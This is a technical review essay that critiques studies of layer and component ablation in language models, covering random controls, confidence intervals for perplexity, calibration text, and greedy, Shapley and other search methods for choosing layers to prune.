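The two attention ratios come from different kinds of removal. In Qwen, Borobia and colleagues skipped each targeted layer entirely, including its feed-forward block. In Falcon, they zeroed the output of one branch and left the rest of the layer running.

| Condition | What the researchers removed | What still ran |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, attention off | 6 attention blocks and 6 feed-forward blocks | 18 linear-attention blocks and 18 feed-forward blocks |
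| Qwen, linear attention off | 18 linear-attention blocks and 18 feed-forward blocks | 6 attention blocks and 6 feed-forward blocks |
| Falcon, attention off | 36 attention branches | 36 state-space branches and 36 feed-forward blocks |
| Falcon, state-space off | 36 state-space branches | 36 attention branches and 36 feed-forward blocks |

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) disabled the first three linear-attention layers of a larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-9B, in two ways. Zeroing only the linear attention raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 10.6 to 1,059, a ratio of 100. Removing the three layers completely raised it to about 60,000, a ratio of roughly 5,700. In loss, these are rises of 4.6 and 8.6 nats, so almost half of the damage from complete removal appeared only when the feed-forward blocks were also removed.

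The proportion could be quite different for attention layers or in the 0.8B model. Getting a figure comparable to Falcon's 3.2 would require zeroing the attention output in Qwen's six attention layers while keeping their feed-forward blocks.

Even then, the removals would differ in size. The technical report *Falcon-H1* (2025) describes a design that gives attention a small share of each layer because larger shares made trial models worse. The 0.5B model has 8 attention heads and 24 state-space heads per layer. The two models also use different tokenizers.

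Borobia and colleagues list the mismatch as a limitation and say the interventions are not directly comparable across architectures. They recommend comparing the two pathways within each model instead. In the companion paper, however, they compare 82 with 3.2 to predict which model's remaining pathway could draft for the full model.

The mismatch also weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that both models use both pathways. The evidence is direct for Falcon, where only the targeted branch stopped contributing, but the loss of six or eighteen feed-forward blocks might account for much of Qwen's collapse. Zeng and colleagues give better evidence that Qwen3.5 models use linear attention. When they zeroed it in the first layer alone and left all the feed-forward blocks in place, the models could no longer look up a value in a short list in the prompt.

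### A random control that depends on one layer

Removing any six layers from a 24-layer model might do as much harm as removing the six attention layers. A matched random control tests this by removing several random sets of six layers in turn.

Borobia and colleagues first compared the effects of targeted and random layer removal on accuracy, using three random draws per condition. Removing Qwen's six attention layers left an average score of 21.0 per cent across the five benchmarks, and removing six random layers left 20.6. For the 18 linear-attention layers, the figures were 20.2 and 19.9. The researchers conclude that accuracy depends mainly on how many layers are disrupted. But removing 18 random layers lowered accuracy barely more than removing 6. All four averages are near what a broken model would score by guessing, so the comparison can't show whether one removal does more damage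 than another.

Perplexity can vary more. In the six-layer control, switching off randomly chosen layers gave a mean perplexity of 41,154 over five draws, compared with 625 when the attention layers were switched off. Borobia and colleagues interpret this 66-fold difference as a sign that the attention layers are highly redundant. However, they also report that the one draw that included layer 0 had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350.

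| Six layers skipped in Qwen | Perplexity | *R* | ln *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attention layers | 625 | 82 | 4.41 |
| Random, mean of all five draws | 41,154 | 5,400 | 8.59 |
| Random, the draw with layer 0 | 204,370 | 26,800 | 10.20 |
| Random, mean of the other four draws | about 350 | 46 | 3.83 |

One random draw, the only one that removed layer 0, accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total behind the mean of 41,154. The attention set never includes layer 0, so the other four draws are the fairer comparison. With only those four, the comparison reverses, and removing the attention layers does about 0.6 nats more damage than removing six random layers. On that evidence, Qwen's attention layers are somewhat more important than an average set of six. The companion paper supports this, where a draft model that skipped a third of Qwen's layers, chosen uniformly, had 12 times the acceptance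 rate of one without the attention layers.

The published standard deviation of 81,609 was already a warning, because it is almost exactly twice the mean. For five positive numbers, the standard deviation (calculated by dividing by five) cannot exceed twice the mean, and it gets that close only when one number is far larger than the rest.

Averaging losses instead of perplexities would have reduced the problem. The average over all five draws would then correspond to a perplexity of at most 1,250, and the 66-fold difference would shrink to a factor of two or less. But the control would still mix draws that removed an exceptionally important layer with draws that did not.

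A better control would match the position of the skipped layers as well as their number. This is easy in Qwen, where choosing one linear-attention layer from each of the six groups, excluding layer 0, gives 2 × 3⁵ = 486 possible sets. Each set is spread through the network much as the attention layers are, and skipping it also removes six feed-forward blocks. A consistent difference between skipping these sets and skipping the attention layers would be much better evidence about the effect of the mechanism type.

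Five control sets are too few in any case. If the attention layers were no different from the control sets, removing them would still give the worst of the six results about one time in six. With 19 control sets, that chance falls to one in twenty. Each extra set needs only one more run over the test text.

The 18-layer control has a different weakness, which is that it removes much the same layers as the condition it is meant to check. Qwen has only six attention layers, so any random set of 18 must include at least 12 of the 18 linear-attention layers, and it has a 75% chance of including layer 0. Removing random sets gave a mean perplexity of 1,748,920, compared with 268,337 for removing the linear-attention layers. Borobia and colleagues take this 6.5-fold difference as a sign of redundancy in linear attention too, but both figures are above the perplexity of uniform guessing. In that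 range, a higher perplexity mostly reflects more confidence in wrong tokens.

A control can also match the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested a hybrid image classifier by comparing each removal with an equally large disturbance, made by shuffling the removed values across channels or flipping their signs. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only image model, removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the matched disturbances did. In the hybrid, the two had nearly the same effect, partly because removing a single block lowered accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average. For a language model, this kind of control could help show whether a layer's particular output matters or any equally large disturbance would do the same harm.

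### Is linear attention the "backbone"?

Borobia and colleagues conclude from the four ratios that linear attention in Qwen and the state-space pathway in Falcon are the backbone of language modelling, and that attention plays a complementary role. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, repeats the claim about Qwen's linear layers, citing the ratios of 35,000 and 82 as the reason.

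For Qwen, the ratios are weaker evidence than they appear, because the linear pathway has three times as many layers, so removing it takes out three-quarters of the network. Dividing the rise in loss by the number of layers gives 0.58 nats per linear-attention layer and 0.74 per attention layer. These averages are rough, because the effects of removing individual layers don't simply add up. In the image model that Kousar and Zia studied, removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals combined. But the averages do show that the gap between the two ratios, 35,200 and 82, is not evidence that a typical linear-attention layer matters more than a typical attention layer.

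Layer 0 may also account for much of the gap. In the random draw that included layer 0, removing six layers raised perplexity to 204,370, not far below the 268,337 from removing all 18 linear-attention layers. oopere removed four linear-attention layers, not including layer 0, and perplexity only tripled. Removing the other 17 linear-attention layers while keeping layer 0 would be a simple test of this.

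In the larger Qwen model, much of what the first layers supply doesn't require mixing information between tokens. Zeng and colleagues replaced linear attention in the first three layers with a linear projection that treats each token separately. Perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7, compared with 1,059 when they zeroed linear attention. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from losing a fixed transformation of each token's vector, which is much simpler than linear attention.

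The Falcon results support the claim better. Each condition removed 36 branches and left every feed-forward block running. Removing the state-space pathway raised log-perplexity by 3.96 nats, compared with 1.15 for attention. The state-space pathway's larger share of heads may explain part of the difference. The study has no random control for Falcon's perplexity. Because each pathway runs through all 36 layers, such a control would have to draw 36 branches at random from all 72.

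The tests also used fairly short text. Borobia and colleagues note that standard benchmarks may not show what the linear and state-space pathways contribute over long contexts. They found a stable pattern at lengths up to 1,024 tokens, but say that tests at 4,000 to 128,000 tokens would be valuable.

### The comparison with a Transformer

Borobia and colleagues repeated the random removals on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Removing six layers multiplied the Transformer's perplexity by 640,763 on average, compared with 5,401 for the hybrid, a 119-fold difference. With 18 layers removed, the factors were 4,700,430 and 229,517, a 20-fold difference. They attribute the hybrid's resilience to neighbouring layers of the other type, which partly compensate for a missing layer.

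However, the hybrid's mean of 5,401 depends on one draw, and the Transformer's mean may also depend on layer 0. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) reports that damage from ablation is much more concentrated on layer 0 in Transformers than in Mamba models, which are built from state-space layers. If the two Qwen models differ in the same way, the 119-fold gap may be due more to their first layers than to compensation throughout the network. Chance could also add to the gap, since a Transformer control with three draws that hit layer 0 would have about three times the mean of a control with one such draw.

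Reporting each draw separately, or excluding layer 0 from all of them, would help to settle the matter, as would testing more models. The comparison includes only one hybrid and one Transformer, from different generations of the Qwen family, so it can't isolate the effect of hybrid design. The Transformer's mean perplexity is also well above the level for uniform guessing, where the size of the ratio has little practical meaning. These figures don't mean that a hybrid will survive the removal of random layers, since the same hybrid lost nearly all its benchmark ability when six were missing.

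### Early, middle and late layers

The layer-by-layer sweep is more useful for deciding what to cut. Borobia and colleagues disabled one component in one layer at a time and averaged the loss of accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Removing an early component reduced accuracy two to five times as much as removing a late one. In Qwen, layer 0 mattered most, though attention layers 3, 7 and 23 also stood out. In Falcon, the first state-space branch mattered most, and removing a single late component of either type had almost no effect.

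They then removed one pathway from a third of Falcon's layers at a time. The scores, in per cent, show that position matters more for some tasks than for others:

| Pathway off | Layers | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56.8 | 40.0 | 73.6 | 51.2 |
| State-space | Early | 25.5 | 2.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| | Middle | 45.4 | 28.0 | 59.2 | 45.7 |
| | Late | 53.8 | 16.0 | 67.6 | 48.5 |
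| Attention | Early | 27.8 | 4.0 | 24.4 | 44.2 |
| | Middle | 44.1 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 41.2 |
| | Late | 55.3 | 26.0 | 65.9 | 49.2 |

Removing the early third of the state-space pathway did almost as much damage as removing all of it. Removing attention in the early layers did just as much damage to the MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores, but lowered the HellaSwag score by only seven points. Without attention in the middle layers, the model still scored 44.1 per cent on MMLU but solved none of the GSM8K problems. Borobia and colleagues infer that attention in these layers is critical for chains of mathematical reasoning.

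The late layers look like the best candidates for removal, but mathematics is again an exception. Removing the late state-space branches lowered the MMLU score by only three points, but it lowered the GSM8K score from 40 to 16 per cent. The GSM8K tests used only 50 problems for each third, so 16 per cent is eight correct answers, but the fall is still too large to put down to chance. The smaller fall after removing late attention, to 26 per cent, is less certain.

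For these models, the sweep supports a cautious rule of protecting the earliest layers, trying to cut late ones first, and testing mathematics separately. The models have fewer than a billion parameters, and Borobia and colleagues say the differences between early and late layers may be larger or smaller in deeper networks. They also treat the measured damage as an upper bound on a component's importance.

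### Internal measures that did not predict accuracy

An engineer might hope to avoid even the layer sweep by inspecting the model's internal vectors. Borobia and colleagues tried this on 512 tokens from WikiText-2. One of their measures uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. They compared the resulting predictions with and without a component, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

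KL = Σ *p*(token) × ln[*p*(token) / *q*(token)]

Here *p* is the baseline prediction and *q* is the prediction with the component disabled. A value of 0 means the two are identical. In Falcon, state-space branches in late layers had by far the largest values, 32.0 nats at layer 30 and 11.1 at layer 33. The highest value for any attention branch was 0.71, at layer 0. For comparison, replacing a completely certain prediction with a uniform guess over Falcon's vocabulary would give 10.4.

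Yet removing a single late component hardly changed benchmark accuracy. Across layers, logit-lens divergence did not correlate significantly with the loss of accuracy in either model (*p* > 0.7). One possible reason is that the logit lens leaves out what later layers do, including any self-repair. Another is that the measure uses encyclopedia text, whereas the benchmarks require the model to choose answers or solve problems.

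The divergence differs from the rise in final loss, so a layer's perplexity ratio might still work even though the divergence failed. The published sweep doesn't settle this because it reports accuracy but not perplexity for single layers.

The researchers also measured how much each layer changes the stream, by dividing the length of the change by the length of the incoming vector. In Qwen, larger changes went with larger losses of accuracy (*r* = 0.35, *p* = 0.006). In Falcon, the correlation was weakly negative (*r* = −0.27, *p* = 0.025). The measure accounts for only 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss in Qwen and 7 per cent in Falcon (*r*²).

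Even the Qwen result may be less secure than its *p*-value of 0.006 suggests. With one point for each of 24 layers, a correlation of 0.35 would have a *p*-value of about 0.09. A value of 0.006 requires about 60 points, so the calculation probably treated several measurements from the same layer as independent. Layer 0 is also an outlier, with a relative change of 1.98, while the average for the other layers is between 0.5 and 0.6. It also lost the most accuracy, so it may have produced much of the correlation by itself.

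## Choosing the test text and the set of layers to remove

The measured increase in perplexity from removing one layer needs an error bar. The increase from removing seven layers has to be measured separately, because it is not the sum of the seven single-layer increases.

### One component, with an error bar

1. Choose text that resembles what the model will read in use. Split it by document into two parts, one for choosing what to remove and one for measuring the result.

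2. Fix everything else that affects the loss: the tokenizer, the length of each passage, the tokens that count towards the score and, for a chat model, whether its chat template surrounds the text.

3. Run the intact and the ablated model on every document, and subtract the first loss from the second.

4. Average these differences. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of documents to get the standard error, build the interval in nats, and take exponentials last.

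Suppose the removal raises the loss by an average of 0.05 nats over 100 documents, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across documents. The standard error is 0.04/√100 = 0.004. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.042 to 0.058 nats, so *R* is 1.051 with an interval of about 1.043 to 1.060.

This calculation weights documents equally, whereas ordinary perplexity weights tokens equally. The two agree if every document has the same number of scored tokens. If lengths vary, a bootstrap can give an interval for the token-weighted figure. Each round draws 100 documents at random with replacement and recomputes the rise over all their tokens. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives the interval.

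Because both versions run on the same documents, the subtraction in step 3 cancels the noise they share. If the intact model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across documents, running the two versions on different sets of 100 documents would give the difference a standard error of about 0.07 nats, which is larger than the effect.

Documents are the right unit for calculating the standard error because tokens in one document share a subject and a style. An ablation that harms the handling of names will raise the loss throughout a biography. With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.01 between the rises in loss on any two tokens in the same document, the true standard error is 3.3 times the one calculated by treating all 100,000 tokens as independent. Even a correct confidence interval covers only other documents of the same kind, so one calculated from encyclopedia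 articles does not apply to computer code.

Picking the layer whose removal appears to raise the loss least biases the estimate for that layer downward. Suppose removing any one of a model's 32 layers truly raises the loss by 0.05 nats, and each measurement has an independent error of 0.004. The lowest measurement will then be about 0.042, only because its error happened to be the most negative. Measuring the chosen layer again on the second half of the documents removes this bias.

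The settings in step 2 can affect perplexity more than the pruning does. Song and colleagues, who developed the SLEB method, scored WikiText-2 in passages of 2,048 tokens and found a perplexity of 9.14 after removing seven layers of LLaMA-2-7B. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* reports 19.5 for the same model and text after SLEB removed only six layers. The most likely reason is shorter passages, which give the model less context for each prediction.

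### How much the calibration text matters

Calibration text has a moderate effect on which layers appear to raise perplexity least when removed. Song and colleagues chose seven layers to remove from LLaMA-2-7B using WikiText-2, then seven using C4, a large collection of web pages. Removing the layers chosen with C4 gave a perplexity of 11.26 on C4, compared with 12.32 for those chosen with WikiText-2, a gap of 0.09 nats. The C4 choice was slightly better even on WikiText-2, at 8.97 against 9.14. In the 13B model, the choice of text changed perplexity by about 2 per cent at most.

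The text can matter more for task accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues pruned Llama2-7B, calibrating on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, gave clearly higher benchmark scores than calibrating on WikiText-2. They suggest this is because instructions are closer to the benchmark tasks.

Using more text improves the ranking only slightly. *Shortened LLaMA* tested calibration sets of 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 samples. With layers chosen by perplexity and the model lightly retrained, the final perplexity was 17.7 with 10 samples and 17.4 with 1,000, and accuracy hardly changed. Zhong and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond 256 samples. Noise that would spoil an estimate of *R* may do little harm to a ranking, because it matters little if two layers swap places when removing either has nearly the same effect on perplexity.

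### Why single costs do not add

Let Δ(*S*) be the rise in loss when an experimenter removes the set of layers *S*. For two layers A and B, the interaction is

Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

The interaction is positive when each layer can compensate for the loss of the other, as in self-repair, and negative when one layer is useful only through the other. If layer A writes something that only layer B reads, removing either raises perplexity as much as removing both, so adding the two increases counts the damage twice. Removing a layer also changes the input to every later layer, so some interaction is likely even between layers with unrelated functions.

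Song and colleagues give an example from OPT-6.7B, which has 32 layers. The seven layers that raised perplexity least when removed individually were 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, which are almost consecutive and near the start. Removing any one of them raised perplexity only a little, but removing all seven raised it a lot. When the researchers remeasured the remaining layers after each removal, they took out layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11 instead, and perplexity stayed much lower.

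Testing every set would settle the matter, but there are 3,365,856 ways to choose seven layers from 32. Researchers use shortcuts instead:

| Method | How it chooses | Model evaluations needed to remove 7 of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking | Score each layer once and remove the seven cheapest | 32 |
| Re-scoring | Remove the cheapest layer, score the rest again, repeat | 203 |
| Shapley estimate | Average each layer's contribution over many partly pruned models | 8,000 in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* |
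| Exhaustive search | Try every set | 3,365,856 |

A toy model shows how the shortcuts differ when two of three layers must be removed. Layers A and B are redundant with each other, so removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 1 nat. Layer C does an unrelated job, and removing it raises the loss by 0.3 nats. One-shot ranking gives A and B scores of 0 and removes both, which raises the loss by 1 nat. Re-scoring also removes A first, but B's score then becomes 1 nat, so C is removed next and the loss rises by only 0.3 nats.

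SLEB applies re-scoring to whole layers, which took 113 seconds on LLaMA-2-7B and about an hour and a half on the 70B model. BlockPruner (Zhong et al.) applies it to attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which doubles the number of candidates. Both methods are greedy, meaning they never restore a component once they have removed it, so they can miss the best set.

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* gives a small example of this on passages from books. Layers 27 and 10 raised perplexity least when removed individually, and re-scoring chose the same pair, which gave a perplexity of 15.4535. Removing layers 10 and 11 instead gave 15.4279, which is better by 0.0017 nats. That difference is too small to matter in practice, and probably too small to detect with the paper's calibration set of ten passages of at most 128 tokens.

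### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Imagine building the model by adding its layers in a random order. A layer's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins, taken over every possible order:

φ(*i*) = average over orders of [*u*(*S* with *i*) − *u*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of layers already present and *u* measures performance. In the toy model, A and B each improve performance by 1 nat if added before the other and by 0 if added after, so each has a value of 0.5. C has a value of 0.3. Removing the two lowest-valued layers takes out C and either A or B, which avoids the mistake of one-shot ranking. But if only one layer is to be removed, this method picks C and loses 0.3 nats, although removing A would lose nothing. This happens because each value is an average over many possible sets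 *S*, while the model will run with only one.

Calculating each layer's exact contribution would require testing every subset of layers, so *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* estimates the contributions. It evaluates 8,000 randomly pruned versions of each 32-layer Transformer, keeping 18 to 30 layers in each version, and scores each one by the intact model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's, which is 1/*R*. It then trains a small network to predict this score from the list of layers kept, and uses the network's predictions for 80,000 more sets of layers to estimate each layer's contribution.

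The small network explained about 94 per cent of the variation in scores for new layer sets of the same sizes as those it was trained on, but 25 per cent when most of the test sets kept only 12 to 16 layers. The sampled sets therefore need to include some that keep more layers than the intended final model and some that keep fewer. When the number of layers kept in each sampled set was not controlled, removing nine layers from LLaMA-2-7B gave a perplexity of 60.0 instead of 24.6.

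The extra work usually gave lower perplexity than SLEB, but not always. After nine removals, WikiText-2 perplexity was 24.6 against SLEB's 27.5 in LLaMA-2-7B, and 45.3 against SLEB's 63.8 in Llama-3-8B. After twelve removals from Llama-3-8B, however, it was 304.5 against SLEB's 126.9.

### What 27.5 against 82.0 compares

A comparison in the same paper seems to show how much re-scoring matters. After nine removals from LLaMA-2-7B, WikiText-2 perplexity was 27.5 with SLEB and 82.0 with the method labelled Shortened-LLaMA, a difference of 1.09 nats. According to an appendix, Shortened-LLaMA ranks layers by perplexity, in which case the two methods would differ only in whether they re-score.

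The lists of removed layers make that doubtful. SLEB first removes the layer that raises perplexity least when removed alone, so a one-shot perplexity ranking on the same text must start with the same layer. But SLEB's first three removals were layers 15, 14 and 24, while Shortened-LLaMA's were 28, 27 and 25. The authors report giving every method the same calibration passages, so different text should not explain the mismatch.

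Shortened-LLaMA removed nine layers, 21 to 29. ShortGPT, which ranks layers by how similar their output is to their input, removed the same nine and so also scored 82.0. Taylor+, the gradient-based score in *Shortened LLaMA*, always protects the first four and last two layers, so layer 29 is the last one it could remove from a 32-layer model. Shortened-LLaMA's 82.0 may therefore have come from Taylor+, though nothing in the comparison confirms this.

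The threefold gap in perplexity probably reflects a different criterion as well as a different search. SLEB removed two separate groups of layers and one isolated layer, while the other method removed a single block of nine layers. Despite this gap, the two pruned models had nearly the same average accuracy on nine benchmarks, at 45.4 and 45.1 per cent.

### Two objectives and seven searches

A fair test of search methods has to hold the criterion fixed. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, removing seven or nine layers without retraining. They ran every search with perplexity on C4 as the objective, and again with a task margin on a collection of commonsense questions. The margin reflects how much higher the model scores right answers than wrong ones. Each calibration set had 64 samples.

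The seven searches included one-shot ranking, re-scoring, and beam search, which extends re-scoring by keeping the five best partial sets at each step. A genetic algorithm recombined good sets, and Bayesian optimisation used the results so far to pick each of 200 trials. The researchers also adapted two published methods, constrained binary optimisation and fast-block-select, to use the same objectives.

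Searches that used perplexity as the objective mostly removed neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the network, while those that used the task margin spread the removals more widely. On the Llama models, the perplexity searches largely selected the same layers. When seven layers were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, two searches typically shared between five and six. On Qwen3-8B they shared only three or four, and no layer appeared in all seven selections.

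The next table gives the median of the seven searches, with the range in brackets. Perplexity is the average over WikiText-2, C4 and LAMBADA, and accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, on which random guessing would score about 37.5 per cent. Before pruning, the three models had perplexities of 10.2, 10.3 and 15.6 and accuracies of 74.6, 75.9 and 74.1 per cent.

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity, guided by perplexity | Perplexity, guided by task margin | Accuracy, guided by perplexity | Accuracy, guided by task margin |
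|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7 | 19.7 (19.4–22.6) | 50 (25–278) | 57.0 (55.5–58.2) | 59.9 (57.6–60.9) |
| | 9 | 28.4 (25.8–46.3) | 139 (80–509) | 52.2 (51.9–54.8) | 53.9 (52.5–54.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 19.8 (19.6–21.0) | 243 (166–1,370) | 57.7 (57.1–60.3) | 59.5 (57.7–62.5) |
| | 9 | 33.1 (25.5–49.9) | 1,175 (1,006–9,507) | 55.6 (54.4–56.4) | 56.3 (53.6–56.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 23.3 (22.9–53.4) | 994 (162–11,033) | 59.9 (56.1–62.4) | 59.8 (55.4–61.0) |
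| | 9 | 29.7 (27.6–120.4) | 967 (61–54,071) | 54.7 (52.5–56.4) | 55.0 (53.1–60.6) |

Using the task margin to guide the cuts multiplied median perplexity by 2.5 to 43 but changed median accuracy by at most three points. Accuracy changed this little even though the task objective had an advantage: its calibration questions came from the training sets of commonsense benchmarks, the same kind of test used to measure accuracy.

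Kim, Yun and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective and its text affects perplexity much more than the choice of search method does, and affects accuracy about as much. They changed the objective and the text together, so the study can't separate their effects. They also used one random seed throughout and reported no error bars.

Their description of the gain from search as marginal fits the Llama models better than Qwen. The clearest comparison uses perplexity on C4, the quantity that the searches were trying to keep low:

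| Model | Layers removed | Intact | One-shot | Re-scoring | Best of seven | Nats saved by the best search over one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7 | 8.31 | 16.71 | 16.70 | 16.70 | 0.00 |
| | 9 | 8.31 | 23.25 | 22.18 | 21.98 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 8.37 | 16.72 | 16.58 | 16.58 | 0.01 |
| | 9 | 8.37 | 22.71 | 21.71 | 21.28 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 13.65 | 22.20 | 19.92 | 19.83 | 0.11 |
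| | 9 | 13.65 | 29.51 | 23.97 | 23.62 | 0.22 |

When nine layers were removed from Qwen3-8B, the best search avoided 0.22 of the 0.77 nats lost with one-shot ranking. Simple re-scoring achieved most or all of the available gain in every row. It was also much faster than beam search. When the task margin was used to choose seven layers to remove from Llama-3-8B, one-shot ranking took 9 minutes and left 58.0 per cent accuracy, re-scoring took 54 minutes and left 60.7 per cent, and beam search took almost four hours and left 60.1 per cent.

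A set of layers that does well on the calibration text can still do badly on other text. When nine layers were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the sets chosen by re-scoring and beam search gave almost the same perplexity on C4, at 21.7 and 21.3 respectively. Their perplexities were 34.8 and 17.9 on WikiText-2, and 93.3 and 37.4 on LAMBADA. Checking the chosen set on a second kind of text takes one more run, and here it would have shown a difference between the methods of at least 0.67 nats in log perplexity.

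### Whether lower perplexity meant higher accuracy

For each model and number of layers removed, Kim, Yun and colleagues also checked whether the searches that produced models with lower perplexity produced more accurate ones. They used a rank correlation, where +1 means that the two orderings match and −1 that they are reversed. Five of the six correlations were negative, with a median of −0.27, so models with lower perplexity tended to be slightly less accurate. When they ranked the searches by task margin instead of perplexity, all six correlations with accuracy were positive, with a median of +0.55.

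Each correlation is based on seven points, some of them duplicates because different searches chose the same layers. The strongest correlations in the study, −0.78 and +0.78, fall just short of the roughly 0.79 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level with seven points. The researchers describe the pattern as a general trend, not a statistically rigorous result.

Choosing sets of layers by perplexity also leaves little variation in perplexity to correlate with other measures. With seven layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity ranged only from 19.6 to 21.0, a difference in loss of 0.07 nats.

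One benchmark, BoolQ, accounts for the negative sign. It consists of yes-or-no questions, and about 62 per cent of the answers are yes. A damaged model that leans towards yes therefore scores near 62 per cent, and one that leans towards no scores near 38. With nine layers removed from Llama-3-8B, the model pruned by one-shot ranking scored 62.5 on BoolQ and the one pruned by beam search scored 44.3, but they averaged 53.3 and 53.4 on the other five tests. Another pruned version scored 37.83 on BoolQ, exactly what it would get by answering no every time.

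When the correlations are recalculated from the published scores without BoolQ, all six are positive for layers chosen by perplexity, with a median of about +0.42. For layers chosen by task margin, the median rises slightly, to about +0.62. The samples are still tiny, but they no longer suggest that choosing layers by perplexity works against accuracy. The change also suggests that an average over six benchmarks can depend heavily on one of them.

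### When re-scoring is worth the time

Other controlled comparisons found much larger gains from re-scoring. Zhong and colleagues removed a fifth to a quarter of each of six models, with and without re-scoring. Dropping re-scoring lowered the average benchmark score from 60.2 to 55.9 in Llama2-7B, from 54.7 to 37.7 in Qwen1.5-7B and from 60.5 to 40.8 in Qwen1.5-14B. Across the six models, the relative loss ranged from 6 to 33 per cent.

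The size of the unit removed probably explains part of the difference. Zhong and colleagues removed attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a one-shot ranking could remove the attention from several neighbouring layers without testing the combined effect. *Shortened LLaMA* found evidence of the same problem. With one-shot ranking and light retraining, removing separate blocks gave a perplexity of 25.2 in a 5.3-billion-parameter model, against 18.6 for removing whole layers. The paper notes that the cuts had left feed-forward blocks next to each other with no attention between them. With re-scoring, Zhong and colleagues found that removing separate blocks worked better than removing whole layers in all six models.

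The benefit of re-scoring also varied by model family, with Qwen models gaining more than Llama models in both studies. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* offers a possible reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, a layer's input resembles mainly the inputs of nearby layers, while in Qwen3 models the resemblance extends across much of the network. When Qwen layers are scored one at a time, many different sets may therefore appear to raise perplexity by almost the same amount, which would also fit the poor agreement between searches on Qwen3-8B. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Baichuan2-7B, from a third family, also lost 31 per cent of its score without re-scoring.

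Each additional removal makes the original scores more out of date, so search helps more when more layers are removed. On all three 8B models, the gain from search was larger when removing nine layers than when removing seven.

An engineer can check whether a search is needed by removing the whole one-shot set in a single run. If perplexity rises by much more than the sum of the rises from removing each component alone, re-scoring is worth trying. For whole layers, re-scoring often takes little enough compute to do anyway.

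### Predicting the cost without every ablation

Smaller components are harder to test one by one because there are more of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and removing a sizeable share of them would take hundreds of thousands of runs if every remaining head were re-scored after each removal. A predictor that needs less compute would help most with these smaller components.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, predict how much removing a component will raise perplexity from how strongly its output affects later components. For a later attention head, they calculate how much the output contributes to the head's raw attention score at each earlier token, then take the standard deviation across tokens, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. For a later feed-forward block, they multiply the output by the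 block's first weight matrix and take the length of the result. They add up these values separately for all later attention heads and all later feed-forward blocks, which gives two totals without disabling any component.

They checked the totals in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they subtracted its output from the input to either later attention blocks or later feed-forward blocks, and measured the change in perplexity. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.72 and 0.96 at every model size. In the largest model, it was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for feed-forward blocks, across 156 tests.

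This is strong evidence about communication between components, but it doesn't quite predict the effect of deleting one. The ablation blocked one channel at a time and left the component's direct contribution to the final prediction in place. A correlation within layers also doesn't show whether removing a head in layer 5 raises perplexity more than removing a head in layer 25. Using the scores to prune a model would be the natural next test.

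Attention sinks offer an even simpler signal. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) scores each head by the average attention weight it gives to the first token. Disabling a single high-scoring head hardly changed MMLU accuracy in any of three models, particularly in the deeper layers. The exception was some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where disabling a high-scoring head occasionally lowered accuracy.

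The sink score predicts accuracy better than it predicts perplexity. At a 25 per cent pruning ratio in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads with the highest sink scores raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6, while another method, based on weights and activations, raised it only to 10.8. But average accuracy on eight tests was 63.1 per cent with the sink score and 57.2 per cent with the other method, compared with 67.3 per cent for the unpruned model. Sok and colleagues computed the scores on questions from MMLU, which was one of the eight tests, though their method also did best on most of the others.

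Similarity between layers is a poor substitute for measured perplexity. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* groups layers with similar inputs and removes the most typical members of each group. After seven removals from Llama-3.1-8B, WikiText-2 perplexity was 27.9. In the study by Kim, Yun and colleagues, all seven perplexity-guided searches left the same model with a perplexity between 13.1 and 14.7. Song and colleagues explain that similarity can mislead because a layer near the start may change the residual stream only slightly, but later layers can amplify that change.

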